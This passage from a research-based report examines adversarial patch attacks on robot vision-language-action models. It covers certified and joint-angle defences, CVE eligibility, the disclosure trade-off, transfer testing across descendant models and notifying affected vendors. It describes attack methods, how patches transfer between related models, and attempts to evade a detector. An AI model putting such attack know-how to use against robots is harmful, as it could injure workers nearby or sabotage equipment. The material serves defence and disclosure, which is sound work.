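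Lu and colleagues tested the method on four models in simulation. Under patch attack, average success with the defence ranged from 83.5% for π0 to 94% for OpenVLA and a faster variant of it. The share of runs that both succeeded and were certified at every step ranged from 61.75% to 94%. These figures depend on how much disagreement the program tolerates between actions. The researchers chose a setting that allowed up to half of unattacked runs to go uncertified. Tolerating more disagreement would certify more runs but make each certificate less meaningful.

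The test on a real arm was less impressive. π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 trials without an attack, 4 of 10 under attack, and 6 of 10 under attack with the defence. Only 3 of the 10 trials with the defence were certified successes. With so few trials, the improvement from 4 to 6 could easily be luck. The defence also needs a lot of computing. With an 8-by-8 grid of squares, one of the settings in the study, the published procedure runs the model at least 66 times for each decision and could run it more than 4,000 times. A robot that must react several times a second would need very fast hardware or a much smaller grid.

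The robot's controller can limit speed, force and workspace without recognising an attack. It applies these limits after the model has chosen a movement, so they work the same way whether a patch, an edited instruction or a hidden trigger caused that movement. An integrator can often set them within days, without the developer's help. They belong in the controller rather than in the model's instructions, because an attack that disrupts the model could also make it ignore an instruction to move slowly.

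With these limits on speed and force, an arm moves fewer parts. The limits also do little to prevent errors that need neither speed nor force, such as gently placing the wrong medicine in a tray. There is no good public data on how much they reduce the harm from adversarial attacks, but they are probably the best measure available for preventing injuries on the day a finding arrives.

### Checking the camera against the joints

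A November 2026 study by Wang and colleagues shows how much an integrator may be able to do without retraining the model. They began by asking why one patch can disrupt many different tasks. Most of the attacks they examined in detail made the model recognise the patch as part of a robot, as if there were a second arm on the table. Another, VLA-Hijack, suppressed the features the model uses to recognise the real arm. Both effects made the model misestimate where the robot was.

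A robot also has sensors in its joints, which a printed image cannot affect. The defence compares the two sources of information in four steps:

1. From the joint angles, the shapes of the robot's parts and the camera's position, the program calculates which squares of the image should contain the robot.
2. It then examines the visual encoder's features for each square. Using clean training images, the researchers had already recorded what robot features and background features normally look like. A square gets a high score if its features fit the robot pattern better than the background pattern.
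3. The program measures how far the high-scoring squares are from where the joints place the robot. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it reports an attack.
4. It works out which squares contributed most to the mismatch, leaving out the robot's true position, and makes the encoder ignore them. It continues until the mismatch falls below the threshold or it has hidden as many squares as it is allowed to.

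The distance in step 3 is

D = √(Σ π_k d_k²),

where d_k is the distance from square *k* to the nearest square that should contain the robot, and π_k is the share of the total robot-likeness found in square *k*. A robot-like patch far from the arm gives a large D. If the encoder finds the robot only where the joints place it, D is close to zero.

In simulation, the researchers scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 perfectly separates attacked images from clean ones. Against patch attacks, the joint check averaged at least 0.99 on OpenVLA and 0.986 on π0. An older method that looks for unusual image features did slightly better against the patches made for π0. But when the attack was a natural-looking picture of a second robot arm, the older method scored 0.78 on OpenVLA and 0.71 on π0, while the joint check scored 0.97 and 0.95. Changes in lighting and background had little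 effect.

The defence also restored most of the robots' performance. Under the attacks, OpenVLA completed at most 10% of its tasks in any group without the defence and between 40% and 75% with it. When there was no attack, it completed 53% to 78%. Against VLA-Hijack, the defence raised π0's success rate in its worst group from 8% to 82%. On clean scenes, the defence changed success rates by no more than three percentage points in either direction, so false alarms had little effect on performance.

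The researchers then tested the defence on a real WidowX arm running OpenVLA, instructed to put a yellow toy duck in a blue bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack and in 5 of 20 with an adversarial patch in view. With the defence switched on, the program detected the attack in all 20 trials, and the arm succeeded in 16. The improvement from 5 to 16 is very unlikely to be luck, but the test covered only one arm, one task and one patch.

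An attacker who knew about the check might design a patch to evade it. Wang and colleagues tried this by including the mismatch score in the attack's objective. The check could still detect the patches that stayed strong, and those it missed did about as little harm as a patch of random noise. This is encouraging, but the team tested only variations of one attack on OpenVLA in one group of tasks. Many defences for image classifiers did well in their inventors' tests but failed when other researchers attacked them.

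The check does not cover attacks that leave the model's perception of the robot intact. For example, a patch could make the model mistake one object for another, so that the arm reaches for the wrong box even though the model locates the gripper correctly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but expect such attacks to transfer less easily between tasks because the attacker may need detailed knowledge of the task and its objects. This offers little protection to a factory whose robot does the same job every day, since the attack only has to work on that job and the staff who see it daily can learn the details.

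The method does not examine instructions either, so it would not detect edited commands like those in *SABER*. It also relies on accurate joint readings, which an attacker with access to the robot's computer could falsify.

An integrator with open weights, a calibrated camera and the robot's dimensions could add this check without waiting for a new base model. A customer who rents a closed model through a cloud service probably could not, because the check needs the encoder's internal features. In that case, the developer would have to add it.

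### Whether the finding can get a CVE number

The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August 2026 and mention AI only once. An organisation that assigns CVE numbers must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, with artificial intelligence and machine learning given as examples. It should also assign a number whether or not a fix is available. The rules therefore do not exclude a flaw merely because it is in a model or because nobody can patch it.

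The CVE rules define a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" that an attacker can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. A flaw in the software around a model clearly qualifies. The assigner can choose whether to count a hidden trigger, because under the rules a product modified to become malicious "MAY" count. A general attack technique does not qualify by itself, since every CVE record must name at least one affected product. It fits better in MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses, where the entry for adversarial inputs gives the example of altered road signs that trick a self-driving vehicle into a dangerous action.

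An attack made for one model is the disputed case. The rules generally exclude physical attacks unless the product has a security feature, claim or policy that defends against them. Their examples of physical attacks involve theft, damage and access to parts such as processors and memory, so it is unclear whether a sticker on a table counts. A finder would have a much easier case to make if the robot maker had advertised resistance to printed patches. The rules also exclude most ways of evading "inherently imperfect detection", so getting past a detector like Wang and colleagues' would not usually be enough for a patch to get a number.

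NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVE numbers to models. If a website passes an attacker's query to its database, NVIDIA argues, the flaw is in the website. Likewise, a model that responds to an adversarial image is working as designed, and the application around it should have detected or contained the problem. NVIDIA adds that a CVE number should help users find and repair something specific, whereas every model is open to such attacks. It allows one exception, for weights with a deliberately planted backdoor.

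The comparison with a database is less convincing for robots. Programmers know how to keep dangerous queries out of a database, but nobody can reliably keep dangerous camera images out of a robot's model. The same attack can also affect some models worse than others, as UPA-RFAS did with OpenVLA and π0, so operators could learn something useful from a number tied to one model. NVIDIA develops GR00T and has an obvious interest in keeping such numbers off its models. But it accepts that the application may deserve a number, so someone who shows that a patch makes a particular robot swing its arm at a worker can request one for that robot's control software.

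GCVE's *CWE-1039*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists only three separate CVE numbers under the weakness for adversarial inputs. One is for a chatbot and another for a network filter. The third, CVE-2025-26644, is for Windows Hello, which signs people in by recognising their face or fingerprint. In April 2025 Microsoft announced that an attacker could fool it with an adversarial input, rated the flaw 5.1 out of 10 and identified the corrected versions of Windows. This is a partial precedent for robots, because it shows that an attack on a recognition model can get a CVE number. But fooling a login clearly breaks a security rule, while a robot that drops a box may only seem to be doing its job badly. It would therefore help a finder to demonstrate that the attack can cause physical harm or a stoppage.

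More specific guidance has been slow to arrive. According to Keller's *No CVE, no problem?*, a security company's blog post, the programme's AI working group formed in August 2024 and concluded early on that prompt injections that only evade detection should generally not get CVE numbers, while those that expose personal data or hidden functions can. The group was still drafting its advice in January 2025, when it briefed the CVE Board (2025). In October it brought the Board a draft playbook and told it that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models. This is close to NVIDIA's position, so a request that names a robot product probably has a better chance than one that names a base model.

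The organisation with the most suitable remit, often the supplier, gets the first chance to assign a CVE number. If it decides before publication that there is no vulnerability, the finder has to go through a dispute process. Once the flaw is public, a supervising body must make its own decision if the supplier refuses or does not answer within 72 hours. A finder with an unusual claim could therefore get a quicker ruling by publishing first, which is a poor incentive. Under the CVE Program's rules, however, an assigner that cannot reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort should assign a number, which favours the finder of a well-documented patch attack.

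It is also unclear how many numbers a shared weakness should get. Products should get a single number if they share the vulnerable code and separate numbers if they do not. Fine-tuned models inherit most of their behaviour from the base model, but their weights are no longer identical. The rules recommend separate numbers when the assigner is unsure, so a weakness in a popular base model could get dozens of numbers even though an operator would regard it as one problem.

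### Whether disclosure helps when there is no patch

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers against borrowing their conclusions about disclosure from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Who benefits more in AI depends partly on whether adequate defences are possible and whether attackers would have made the same discovery on their own. Disclosure therefore protects people less when a flaw is hard to fix. On this view, publishing a patch attack on an open model may give attackers a tool and defenders very little.

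Operators hardly ever update factory controllers, so flaws in robots differ less from flaws in conventional software than they seem to. It is fairer to compare them with industrial flaws that have a patch operators have not installed.

Published attacks have also led to defences. Wang and colleagues developed their check by comparing attacks from several research groups, including VLA-Hijack, which had appeared only six months earlier. These attacks all disturbed perception of the robot, a shared feature that would have been much harder to find if each group had privately told one developer and published nothing. CertVLA's researchers also tested their method on published patches and object textures. Five of them had helped create UPA-RFAS, so they could have built a defence against that attack in private, but the University of Arizona team that developed the joint check did not have this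 advantage.

This reply has limits. The benefit came months after the attacks were published, while an attacker can print a patch the same afternoon. There is no public evidence that any factory uses either defence. The researchers needed to know how the attacks worked, but this does not mean the public needed a ready-to-print image for a model in commercial use.

Compensating controls are a better answer because they help immediately. An operator can slow the arm, control what enters the camera's view, and stop the robot when something unfamiliar appears on the table. These measures don't require repairing the model, but the operator has to know about the danger. The FDA already accepts such controls for medical devices.

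Shevlane and Dafoe's concern remains strongest where such controls are impractical. A delivery robot on a pavement will see whatever people stick on walls, and few households will supervise what their robot's camera can see. The concern is also stronger for closed models, because an attacker without the weights would have more trouble finding the same attack. For an open model in a factory, an attacker can already follow published recipes, and the operator can act on a warning. In that case, the difficulty of fixing the model is a reason to withhold the finished adversarial patch, at least for a time, but not a good reason to keep the weakness from operators.

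The table sets out what the finder can expect. Only the time for software flaws comes from recorded cases, and the others are estimates.

| Finding | Who can fix it | Likely time | Does secrecy help? | CVE number under the current rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw around the model | Whoever maintains the software | Two to four months with a willing maker | Yes, until a fix is ready | Yes |
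| Hidden trigger in one set of weights | The hosting site and developer, then each integrator | Hours to withdraw the file, weeks to rebuild robots | Briefly | Possible, at the assigner's discretion |
| Attack made for one model | The developer by retraining, or an integrator by adding a check. Operators can reduce the risk | Months for retraining, days for speed limits | A little if the weights are open, more if they are closed | Disputed. A request that names a robot and shows harm has the best chance |
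| General technique | No single company. Researchers develop defences, and operators can reduce the risk | Years | Rarely | No, unless the finder shows that it affects a particular product |

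## Testing which robots share the weakness

An adversarial patch made on one model may work on every robot built from the same base model, or on very few of them. Researchers say an attack transfers when it succeeds on a model or task other than the one it was made on. Published experiments have found strong transfer between some related models, but the results vary so much, even among models with the same base, that a finder has to test for it.

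### From OpenVLA to its fine-tuned relatives

UPA-RFAS is an attack designed to work on models whose weights the attacker cannot see. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026, Lu, Yu and colleagues made the attack's patches using versions of OpenVLA-7B and tested them on other models fine-tuned from it. Each patch covered about 5% of the camera image, in a spot where it hid none of the objects in the task. The team ran 100 simulated trials in each of the four LIBERO task groups.

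OpenVLA-oft-w is a single descendant trained on all four groups of tasks together. Its average success fell from 98.25% to 5.75%. The researchers also tested OpenVLA-oft, four variants that each learned one group of tasks, and their average fell from 97% to 43.5%. Within that 43.5% average, success ranged from 3% for the variant trained on long tasks to 66% for the one trained on spatial tasks.

These figures do not quite show that models inherit a flaw from their base model. The patch came from a copy of OpenVLA-7B already fine-tuned on LIBERO's long tasks. That copy shared both a base model and simulated scenery with the models the patch was tested on.

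The paper's "physical" setting is closer to what a finder wants to know. In that setting, the patch was made using the original OpenVLA-7B and BridgeData V2, a collection of about 60,000 recordings of real robots. It lowered the success rate of OpenVLA-oft-w from 98.25% to 40.25%, and the success rate of the separate variants from 97% to 61.5%. "Physical" refers only to the images used to make the patch, and Wang and colleagues used the word the same way in their 2025 patch study. The trials in both settings took place in the simulator, so 40.25% is not a success rate for real robots.

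Any unfamiliar object in view can also make a robot fail. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that a harmless picture raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%, so a finder who compares an adversarial patch only with an empty table will overstate the attack's effect. Unfamiliarity cannot explain much of the drop in OpenVLA-oft-w's success rate, though, because the model still succeeded 91.25% of the time with one of the older patches in the same "physical" test.

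### Weaker results on π0

π0 differs from OpenVLA in its language backbone, training data and action decoder. When Lu and colleagues tried their patches on it, average success fell from 92% to 86% with the simulated patch and to 83.5% with the "physical" one. A harmless picture might do nearly as much. In Han and colleagues' tests, one raised the failure rate of π0-FAST, a close relative, from 14.5% to 20.8%. Wang and colleagues had an equally modest result in 2025 on another unrelated model, LLaRA, whose failure rate rose by 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on the difficulty of the task.

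Wang and colleagues, the University of Arizona team behind the joint check, tested whether patches transfer between tasks in November 2026. They made patches for π0 using only the spatial tasks, then tried them on all four task groups.

| π0's success in simulation | Spatial | Goal | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95% | 93% | 95% | 85% |
| UPA-RFAS | 53% | 85% | 97% | 70% |
| EDPA, another patch attack | 72% | 94% | 95% | 65% |
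| VLA-Hijack | 12% | 40% | 25% | 8% |

UPA-RFAS and EDPA had little effect on the goal and object tasks but a noticeable effect on the long ones. VLA-Hijack was effective everywhere. A finder who had tried only EDPA on the goal and object tasks would have concluded that π0 was safe there, even though another patch could have stopped most of the runs.

The same problem arises in transfer between models. Under UPA-RFAS, π0-FAST failed in 26% of trials, not far above the 20.8% for a harmless picture. Han and colleagues then made a patch on π0-FAST itself, and the model failed every time. When a patch made on one model does not work on another, it is most likely a poor match for the new model, and a different patch may still succeed.

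### What ancestry predicts

OpenVLA and another VLA, UniVLA, both descend from Prismatic-7B, a public model that handles images and text but does not control robots. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) made patches on Prismatic-7B without using either robot model. They then repeated the experiment with two models less closely related to OpenVLA.

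| Source of the patch | What it shares with OpenVLA | OpenVLA's average success |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | | 68.75% |
| Random noise | | 48.98% |
| Prismatic-7B | Direct ancestor | 33.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Language backbone, but not the visual encoder | 43.78% |
| PaliGemma-3B | Neither the backbone nor the full encoder | 48.73% |

Patches worked better when they came from a more closely related model, and the one from PaliGemma-3B did no more harm than noise. LLaVA's result suggests that sharing a visual encoder matters more than sharing a language backbone. Outside robotics, *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI agents that browse the web. An attack made on Phi-3 Vision succeeded 88.3% of the time on its successor, Phi-3.5 Vision, while success rates between different model families ranged from 4.5% to 23.8%.

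π0.5 did not follow the pattern. It descends from PaliGemma-3B, yet patches made on PaliGemma never brought its average success below 92.2%, compared with 94.6% for random noise. A patch made on OpenVLA, which is not its ancestor, brought it down to 82.9%. Pang and colleagues suggest that training changed much of what π0.5 had inherited, and that its flow-matching decoder smooths out disturbances. They did not test the two explanations separately. Neither makes the model robust, because Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, made π0.5 fail in nearly every simulated run by using its weights to alter the camera images very slightly.

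Even models with the same ancestor and design can react very differently to the same patch. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the original OpenVLA-7B and real images to make one patch, then tested it on 12 models in simulation, with 500 trials on each. Four OpenVLA variants failed in at least 99% of trials. Four variants of CronusVLA, which uses several camera frames at once, failed in 11% to 26% of trials, compared with 4% to 14% without a patch.

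The results for UniVLA were the most uneven. The variant trained on object tasks failed every time, while the one trained on goal tasks failed only 17.8% of the time. A finder who tested only the goal variant might have concluded that the whole family was safe. But when Fu and colleagues made a new patch using the object variant, the goal variant failed in 78% of trials.

Ancestry therefore helps testers choose which models to test first, especially if those models still use the same visual encoder. It doesn't reliably predict how badly a particular descendant will be affected, and a model with no known relation to the base model may still be vulnerable.

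### An order for the tests

The first three tests below need only a computer and downloaded weights. The last needs a robot and can injure someone, so it makes sense to run it only after the others have shown what to expect.

1. Begin with the base model, in the exact version that the attack came from. This confirms the finding and provides a figure to compare with later results. Some base models cannot complete simulated tasks before fine-tuning. In that case, the finder can measure how much the patch changes the model's chosen movements on recorded camera images.
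2. Test one fine-tuned descendant, preferably one that somebody else trained on different tasks. If it fails, other descendants are probably at risk too. If it does not, try a second, since the UniVLA variants differed so much.
3. Test an unrelated model with a different visual encoder, language backbone and action decoder. For a flaw found in OpenVLA, π0 would be a reasonable choice. If the attack works there too, the problem extends beyond one family, and many more companies may need to know.
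4. Test a real robot, with its owner's consent, its speed and force limits on and nobody within reach. The finder should record what the model requested as well as what the arm did, because the limits could hide a dangerous command.

Each test should compare three conditions: no patch, a harmless picture, and the adversarial patch. The harmless picture should match the patch in size and position, and the finder should mix the conditions in random order so that a change in lighting or a worn gripper does not affect only one of them. The results should also report the patch's size, because a model that resists a small patch may fail with a larger one. In Lu and colleagues' "physical" setting, the separately fine-tuned variants succeeded 79.75% of the time when the patch covered 3% of the image, but only 20.75% when it covered 10%.

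### How many trials are enough

Suppose an attacked robot completes its task in all 20 of its trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

A robot that fails one job in seven could therefore pass the test. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a slightly more cautious limit for the same result, equivalent to a 16.8% failure rate, because it uses a two-sided interval. By the one-sided formula above, the finder would need 59 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 5%, and 299 to rule out one above 1%.

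Most robots also fail occasionally without an attack, so the finder usually has to compare two failure rates, which takes more trials. According to *Physical AI*, a test needs about 356 trials at each rate to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% and a 70% success rate. By a similar calculation, detecting a drop in a robot's success rate from 95% to 85% takes roughly 140 trials with the harmless picture and 140 with the adversarial patch.

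Studies in simulation often run this many trials, but hardware tests seldom do. The Arizona team ran 20 trials per condition on its real arm, and Lu and colleagues tried three real tasks three times each. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 trials per task, because ten leave an uncertainty of about ±19 to 30 percentage points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) also arrives at about 100 for real robots, though it notes that a team at the Toyota Research Institute chose 50 on hardware and 200 in simulation.

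Showing that a robot is affected takes far fewer trials than showing that it is not. Suppose a robot completes all five runs with a harmless picture and fails all five with the adversarial patch. If the patch made no difference, the chance that all five failures would fall in the attacked runs is 1 in 252. Ten runs may therefore give a finder good evidence that one robot is affected, while supporting a claim that another is "not affected" could take several hundred.

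These calculations assume that the trials are independent. *CORE-RL* (2026), which uses the same kind of exact limit, resets its simulator to a new random state before every trial. Trials on a real robot are harder to keep independent. If a robot does 20 jobs in one session under the same lights, with the patch in the same spot, the results contain less information than 20 independent trials would. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory in which each job depends on how the previous one ended, recommends treating the whole run as the unit of analysis or accounting for the dependence between jobs.

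More trials on the same model also cannot show whether a whole family is vulnerable. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes a similar point about unfamiliar objects: the number of different objects matters more than the number of attempts. Five hundred trials on one descendant give a precise result for that descendant alone. If a finder picked three descendants at random and found none affected, as many as 63% of all descendants could still be vulnerable. For the same reason, many trials with one patch are not evidence about other patches.

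### Closed robots, simulated results and missing records

A finder cannot run all of these tests on a closed model such as Gemini Robotics. Han and colleagues note that closed robot systems rarely give outsiders access to their internals. Their attack can work from a model's predicted actions alone, but making a patch takes about 200,000 queries by default, which is impractical on a physical robot. The finder could still buy a closed robot and show it a patch made on a related open model. If the robot fails much more often than it does with a harmless picture, it is affected. Otherwise, the finder should record the result as "unknown", because π0-FAST largely withstood a patch made for another model but failed every time with one made for it.

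Simulated failure rates may also be wrong for real machines. Lu and colleagues expect attacks to be harder on hardware, because there is more clutter and motion blur and a robot's smoothing of its movements can make up for some bad decisions. Real arms have still failed often. Wang and colleagues reported an average failure rate of 43% in 2025, counting only tasks that the model could do without the patch. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a PiPER arm without a defence succeeded only 20.3% of the time with printed patches in view. The arms, tasks and patches differed, so these figures can't be used as a general way to convert simulated failure rates to real ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones, which could reduce the cost of testing,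 but the finder would still need some real trials.

Missing records of ancestry are a more basic obstacle, because a finder cannot look for descendants that nobody has listed. A useful record would name the exact version of the base model, the visual encoder, the language backbone and the type of action decoder, and state which of these parts the robot maker retrained. With only the language backbone listed, a finder would have greatly overestimated how well LLaVA-1.5 could stand in for OpenVLA. A finder who didn't know about the later training would also have overestimated how exposed π0.5 was to its ancestor's flaws.

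Developers have some reason to keep this information private. Pang and colleagues point out that their attack depends on knowing the ancestor, so concealing it would make the attack considerably harder. But there are few popular public ancestors, and an attacker could prepare a patch for each. An integrator without a record might never learn that a published finding applied to its robots. A developer could give its integrators the record without publishing it.

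## Whom to notify when many robot makers use the same model

A finder who knows that an attack works on several robots with the same base model has to warn the robots' makers, but may not know who most of them are. The same problem has already come up with factory controllers and medical devices. In 2019 and 2020, researchers published three sets of flaws in small pieces of networking software that dozens of companies had built into their products. Identifying the software's suppliers was fairly easy, but finding the companies that used it took months, and in a few cases years.

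### URGENT/11: an old component in other companies' systems

In July 2019, the security company Armis announced URGENT/11, a set of eleven flaws in IPnet, a TCP/IP stack (the software that lets a device send and receive data over a network). IPnet was part of VxWorks, a Wind River operating system that ran on more than 2 billion devices, including factory controllers and patient monitors. Six of the flaws let an attacker run programs on a device remotely. Armis told Wind River privately, and they worked together on fixes and on notifying manufacturers (Armis, 2019). Wind River released a corrected version on 19 July, shortly before the announcement.

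These notices went to Wind River's customers, but other companies used IPnet too. Its original developer, Interpeak, had sold it to makers of other operating systems and devices before Wind River bought the company in 2006. Interpeak's buyers usually received a permanent licence and a single copy of the code, with few or no updates. Some bought IPnet through resellers, and nobody can now trace all the buyers.

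A hospital helped expose the gap when Armis's monitoring software found IPnet in its Alaris infusion pumps, made by BD. When the hospital asked, BD said it did not believe the pumps were affected, since they did not run VxWorks. A few days after the July announcement, BD took a pump to a device-hacking event at the DEF CON conference, where Armis's researchers crashed it within about half an hour. Armis's *URGENT/11 Affects Additional RTOSs Highlights Risks on Medical Devices* (2019) explains that the pump ran OSE, a different operating system that included a copy of IPnet. BD apparently did not know that the operating system it had bought contained IPnet. An integrator could similarly fail to realize that its robots use OpenVLA if it bought a version that someone else had fine-tuned and renamed.

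On 1 October 2019 Armis named six more systems that had used IPnet. CISA asked their suppliers what they could do, and the answers in its *Interpeak IPnet TCP/IP Stack (Update E)* are not very encouraging. ENEA, which makes OSE, had no IPnet customers with a support contract in the United States. Green Hills Software had informed its affected users. Microsoft had never shipped IPnet with its ThreadX system, but cautioned that hardware makers might have combined the two. The TRON Forum publishes only a specification, which other organisations implement, so it offered to email its members. The latest version of the advisory, from 2024, still lists no reply from IP Infusion.

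SecurityWeek's *Urgent/11 Flaws Impact More RTOS Used by Medical, Industrial Devices* reports that the FDA also noted that some manufacturers held licences to keep using IPnet after its supplier stopped supporting it. A supplier has little reason to keep contact details for such customers. The FDA asked manufacturers to work with hospitals and clinics to determine which devices were affected.

There is no reliable count of the vendors involved. Armis counted more than 30 advisories by October 2019. Rockwell Automation (2019) published its first advisory on 30 July, investigated again after the October announcement and finished on 16 November. CISA added a link to Mitsubishi Electric's advisory in February 2020, and one to an advisory from IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, in September 2024. IDEC may have warned its customers earlier, but anyone relying on CISA's list waited five years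 for that link.

Many devices also stayed unpatched after their vendors had been found. In December 2020 Armis reported that 97% of the industrial devices affected by URGENT/11 remained unpatched. Armis has a commercial interest in this figure because it sells a product that finds such devices, but the figure is consistent with the low update rates that Dodson and colleagues recorded for factory controllers.

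### SweynTooth: each chip maker told its own customers

In February 2020, researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design published a dozen flaws in Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link common in wearable and medical devices. They called the flaws SweynTooth. Someone within radio range could freeze or crash a device, or in some cases bypass its security. The flaws were in development kits that seven chip makers, including Texas Instruments and NXP, had supplied to companies that built finished products with them.

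The Hacker News (2020) put the number of products at at least 480. The researchers, from the university's ASSET Group, traced them through the identification numbers that companies register when they qualify a Bluetooth product. Some of the listed products may not have been vulnerable, but the register let outsiders find companies that had never heard of them. There is no comparable public register of the base models used in robots.

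Accounts differ on who received advance notice. According to The Hacker News, the researchers told all the affected vendors in 2019. CISA's *SweynTooth Vulnerabilities* states that the report came out without coordination with some affected vendors or advance coordination with CISA. Both could be true if the researchers told the chip makers and CISA also counted the companies that sold finished devices. SecurityWeek reports that each chip maker was contacting its own product makers separately. A company that sold an inhaler or a smart lock therefore depended on its supplier to pass on the warning.

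Dialog, Microchip and STMicroelectronics had not patched some of their chips when the researchers published, so some device makers had no patch to install even if they had heard about the flaws. CSA Singapore's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE) Devices* (2020) lists an eighth supplier, Zephyr. The US health department's cybersecurity centre, HC3 (2020), reported that non-disclosure agreements were keeping some of the flaws secret, so a hospital could not have checked for all of them. Singapore's regulator of medical devices, HSA (2020), issued its first notice in March and was still updating it in July.

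### Ripple20: customers of customers

The search for vendors is best documented for Ripple20, a set of 19 flaws in a networking library from Treck, a small software company. The security company JSOF began studying the library in September 2019. *19 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Amplified by the Supply Chain* describes how JSOF struggled at first to get a response from Treck, which was consulting its lawyers. JSOF wrote to a few companies that it knew used the library, including HP and Intel, and asked them to put it in touch with Treck, which then cooperated. A finder who gets no reply from a model developer could likewise ask a known integrator for an introduction.

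Treck could not give JSOF its customer list, partly because of non-disclosure agreements. Treck notified its customers itself, and JSOF compiled its own list. JSOF identified a network traffic signature for Treck's library and gave it to two other security companies, CyberMDX and Forescout, which searched their clients' networks for matching devices. JSOF also passed lists of users to CERT/CC and CISA, which could send notices to many companies at once.

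Many of the companies they were looking for had never dealt with Treck. JSOF's chief executive, Shlomi Oberman, told SC Media that many affected vendors were clients of Treck's clients. The software also had a separate Japanese branch. Treck had worked with Elmic Systems in the 1990s, and after they parted, Elmic sold its own version in Asia as Kasago. Elmic stopped answering JSOF after a short exchange of emails. CERT/CC then brought in its Japanese counterpart, JPCERT/CC, which took over contact with Elmic and its customers.

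Treck had a patch ready by about the end of March 2020. JSOF had agreed to wait 90 days before publishing, but extended this to more than 120 because some vendors asked for more time. When JSOF published on 16 June, it listed 79 vendors. Binary Defense, another security company, counted eight confirmed as vulnerable, five that had reported they were unaffected and 66 whose status was still unknown after months of private work.

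Publication helped identify more vendors. Tenable's *Ripple20* reports another 34 vendors and 47 devices that might be affected. CERT/CC's public record includes statements from Toshiba, dated 19 August, and Mitsubishi Electric, dated 25 September, that they were still investigating. CISA's *Treck TCP/IP Stack (Update I)* added IDEC in September 2024, more than four years after the first version.

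Even the vendors that JSOF found did not all have the same problem. Treck sold its library as source code, which buyers could alter. CERT/CC lists Ricoh as affected by one of the 19 flaws, Fujitsu by three and Baxter by all of them. Green Hills Software, which built its own product on Treck's code, argued that its changes made the flaws far less severe. In *False Alarms and Close Calls*, Critchley and Latonick (2020) disputed the official severity of some of the flaws and concluded that the CVE and CVSS systems do not work for embedded devices. A single severity score cannot describe dozens of altered copies, but their conclusion is too sweeping because a CVE number at least let all these companies refer to the same flaw.

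Treck seems to have profited from the episode, because several customers renewed their support contracts to get the patches. A developer of robot models that sells support would have a similar reason to tell integrators about flaws.

| | URGENT/11 | SweynTooth | Ripple20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared part | IPnet networking software | Bluetooth kits from at least seven suppliers | Treck's networking library |
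| Companies affected | No reliable total. More than 30 advisories by October 2019 | No reliable total. About 480 products potentially affected | 79 vendors listed at publication, most of them unconfirmed, and 34 more possible ones later |
| How finders traced them | Monitoring of customers' networks | Bluetooth qualification numbers | Network signatures, known customers and national coordinators |
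| Who was missed | Users of six other systems that had included IPnet | Some device makers, and CISA itself | Customers of Treck's customers. JSOF could not reach the Japanese branch without help |
| Late notices | More than two months for the six other systems, five years for one vendor on CISA's list | A regulator was still updating its notice five months later | Three months for Mitsubishi Electric, four years for one vendor on CISA's list |

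### What a base model changes

Treck knew its direct customers because it had contracts with them. The developer of an open model may not know even its direct users, and companies can pass copies to one another without the developer's knowledge.

Developers can reduce this problem by requiring users to log in and share their contact details before downloading a model, which hosting sites such as Hugging Face support. This would be a small burden for integrators, but the resulting list would also include many students and hobbyists, and would omit companies that got their copy from somebody else. Finders can also look for public evidence of who uses a model, since companies that share fine-tuned models online often name the base model, and some robot makers advertise it.

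A model is harder to detect from outside than a networking library. Treck's code could be recognised in the network traffic of any device that used it, so Forescout could search thousands of networks without opening any machines. A VLA inside a robot has no such signature. An integrator can't identify the model by comparing its file's checksum (a short code calculated from the file's contents) with the original's, because fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the checksum. The number and size of the network's layers usually stay the same, so an engineer with access to the file could still recognise the model family. An outsider would have to show the robot a test image.

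Fine-tuning also makes the effect of an attack harder to predict than it was for altered copies of Treck's code. Green Hills could compare its code with Treck's and explain which flaws remained. An integrator cannot tell from its model's weights whether an adversarial patch will work, and the UniVLA tests showed that results for one fine-tuned model are weak evidence about another. A useful notice would therefore include a small test kit with the adversarial patch, a harmless picture of the same size, and instructions for comparing their effects. Without the kit, integrators may reply as BD did, based on what they believe is in the product.

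The largest difference is who can act. In all three cases, device makers could not pass on a correction until the component's supplier wrote one, so it made sense to tell the supplier first and give it time. With an adversarial patch, the integrator may be the only one able to act quickly, so it needs to hear about the attack as soon as someone confirms it, even if the developer has made no progress.

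### Guidance for cases with many companies

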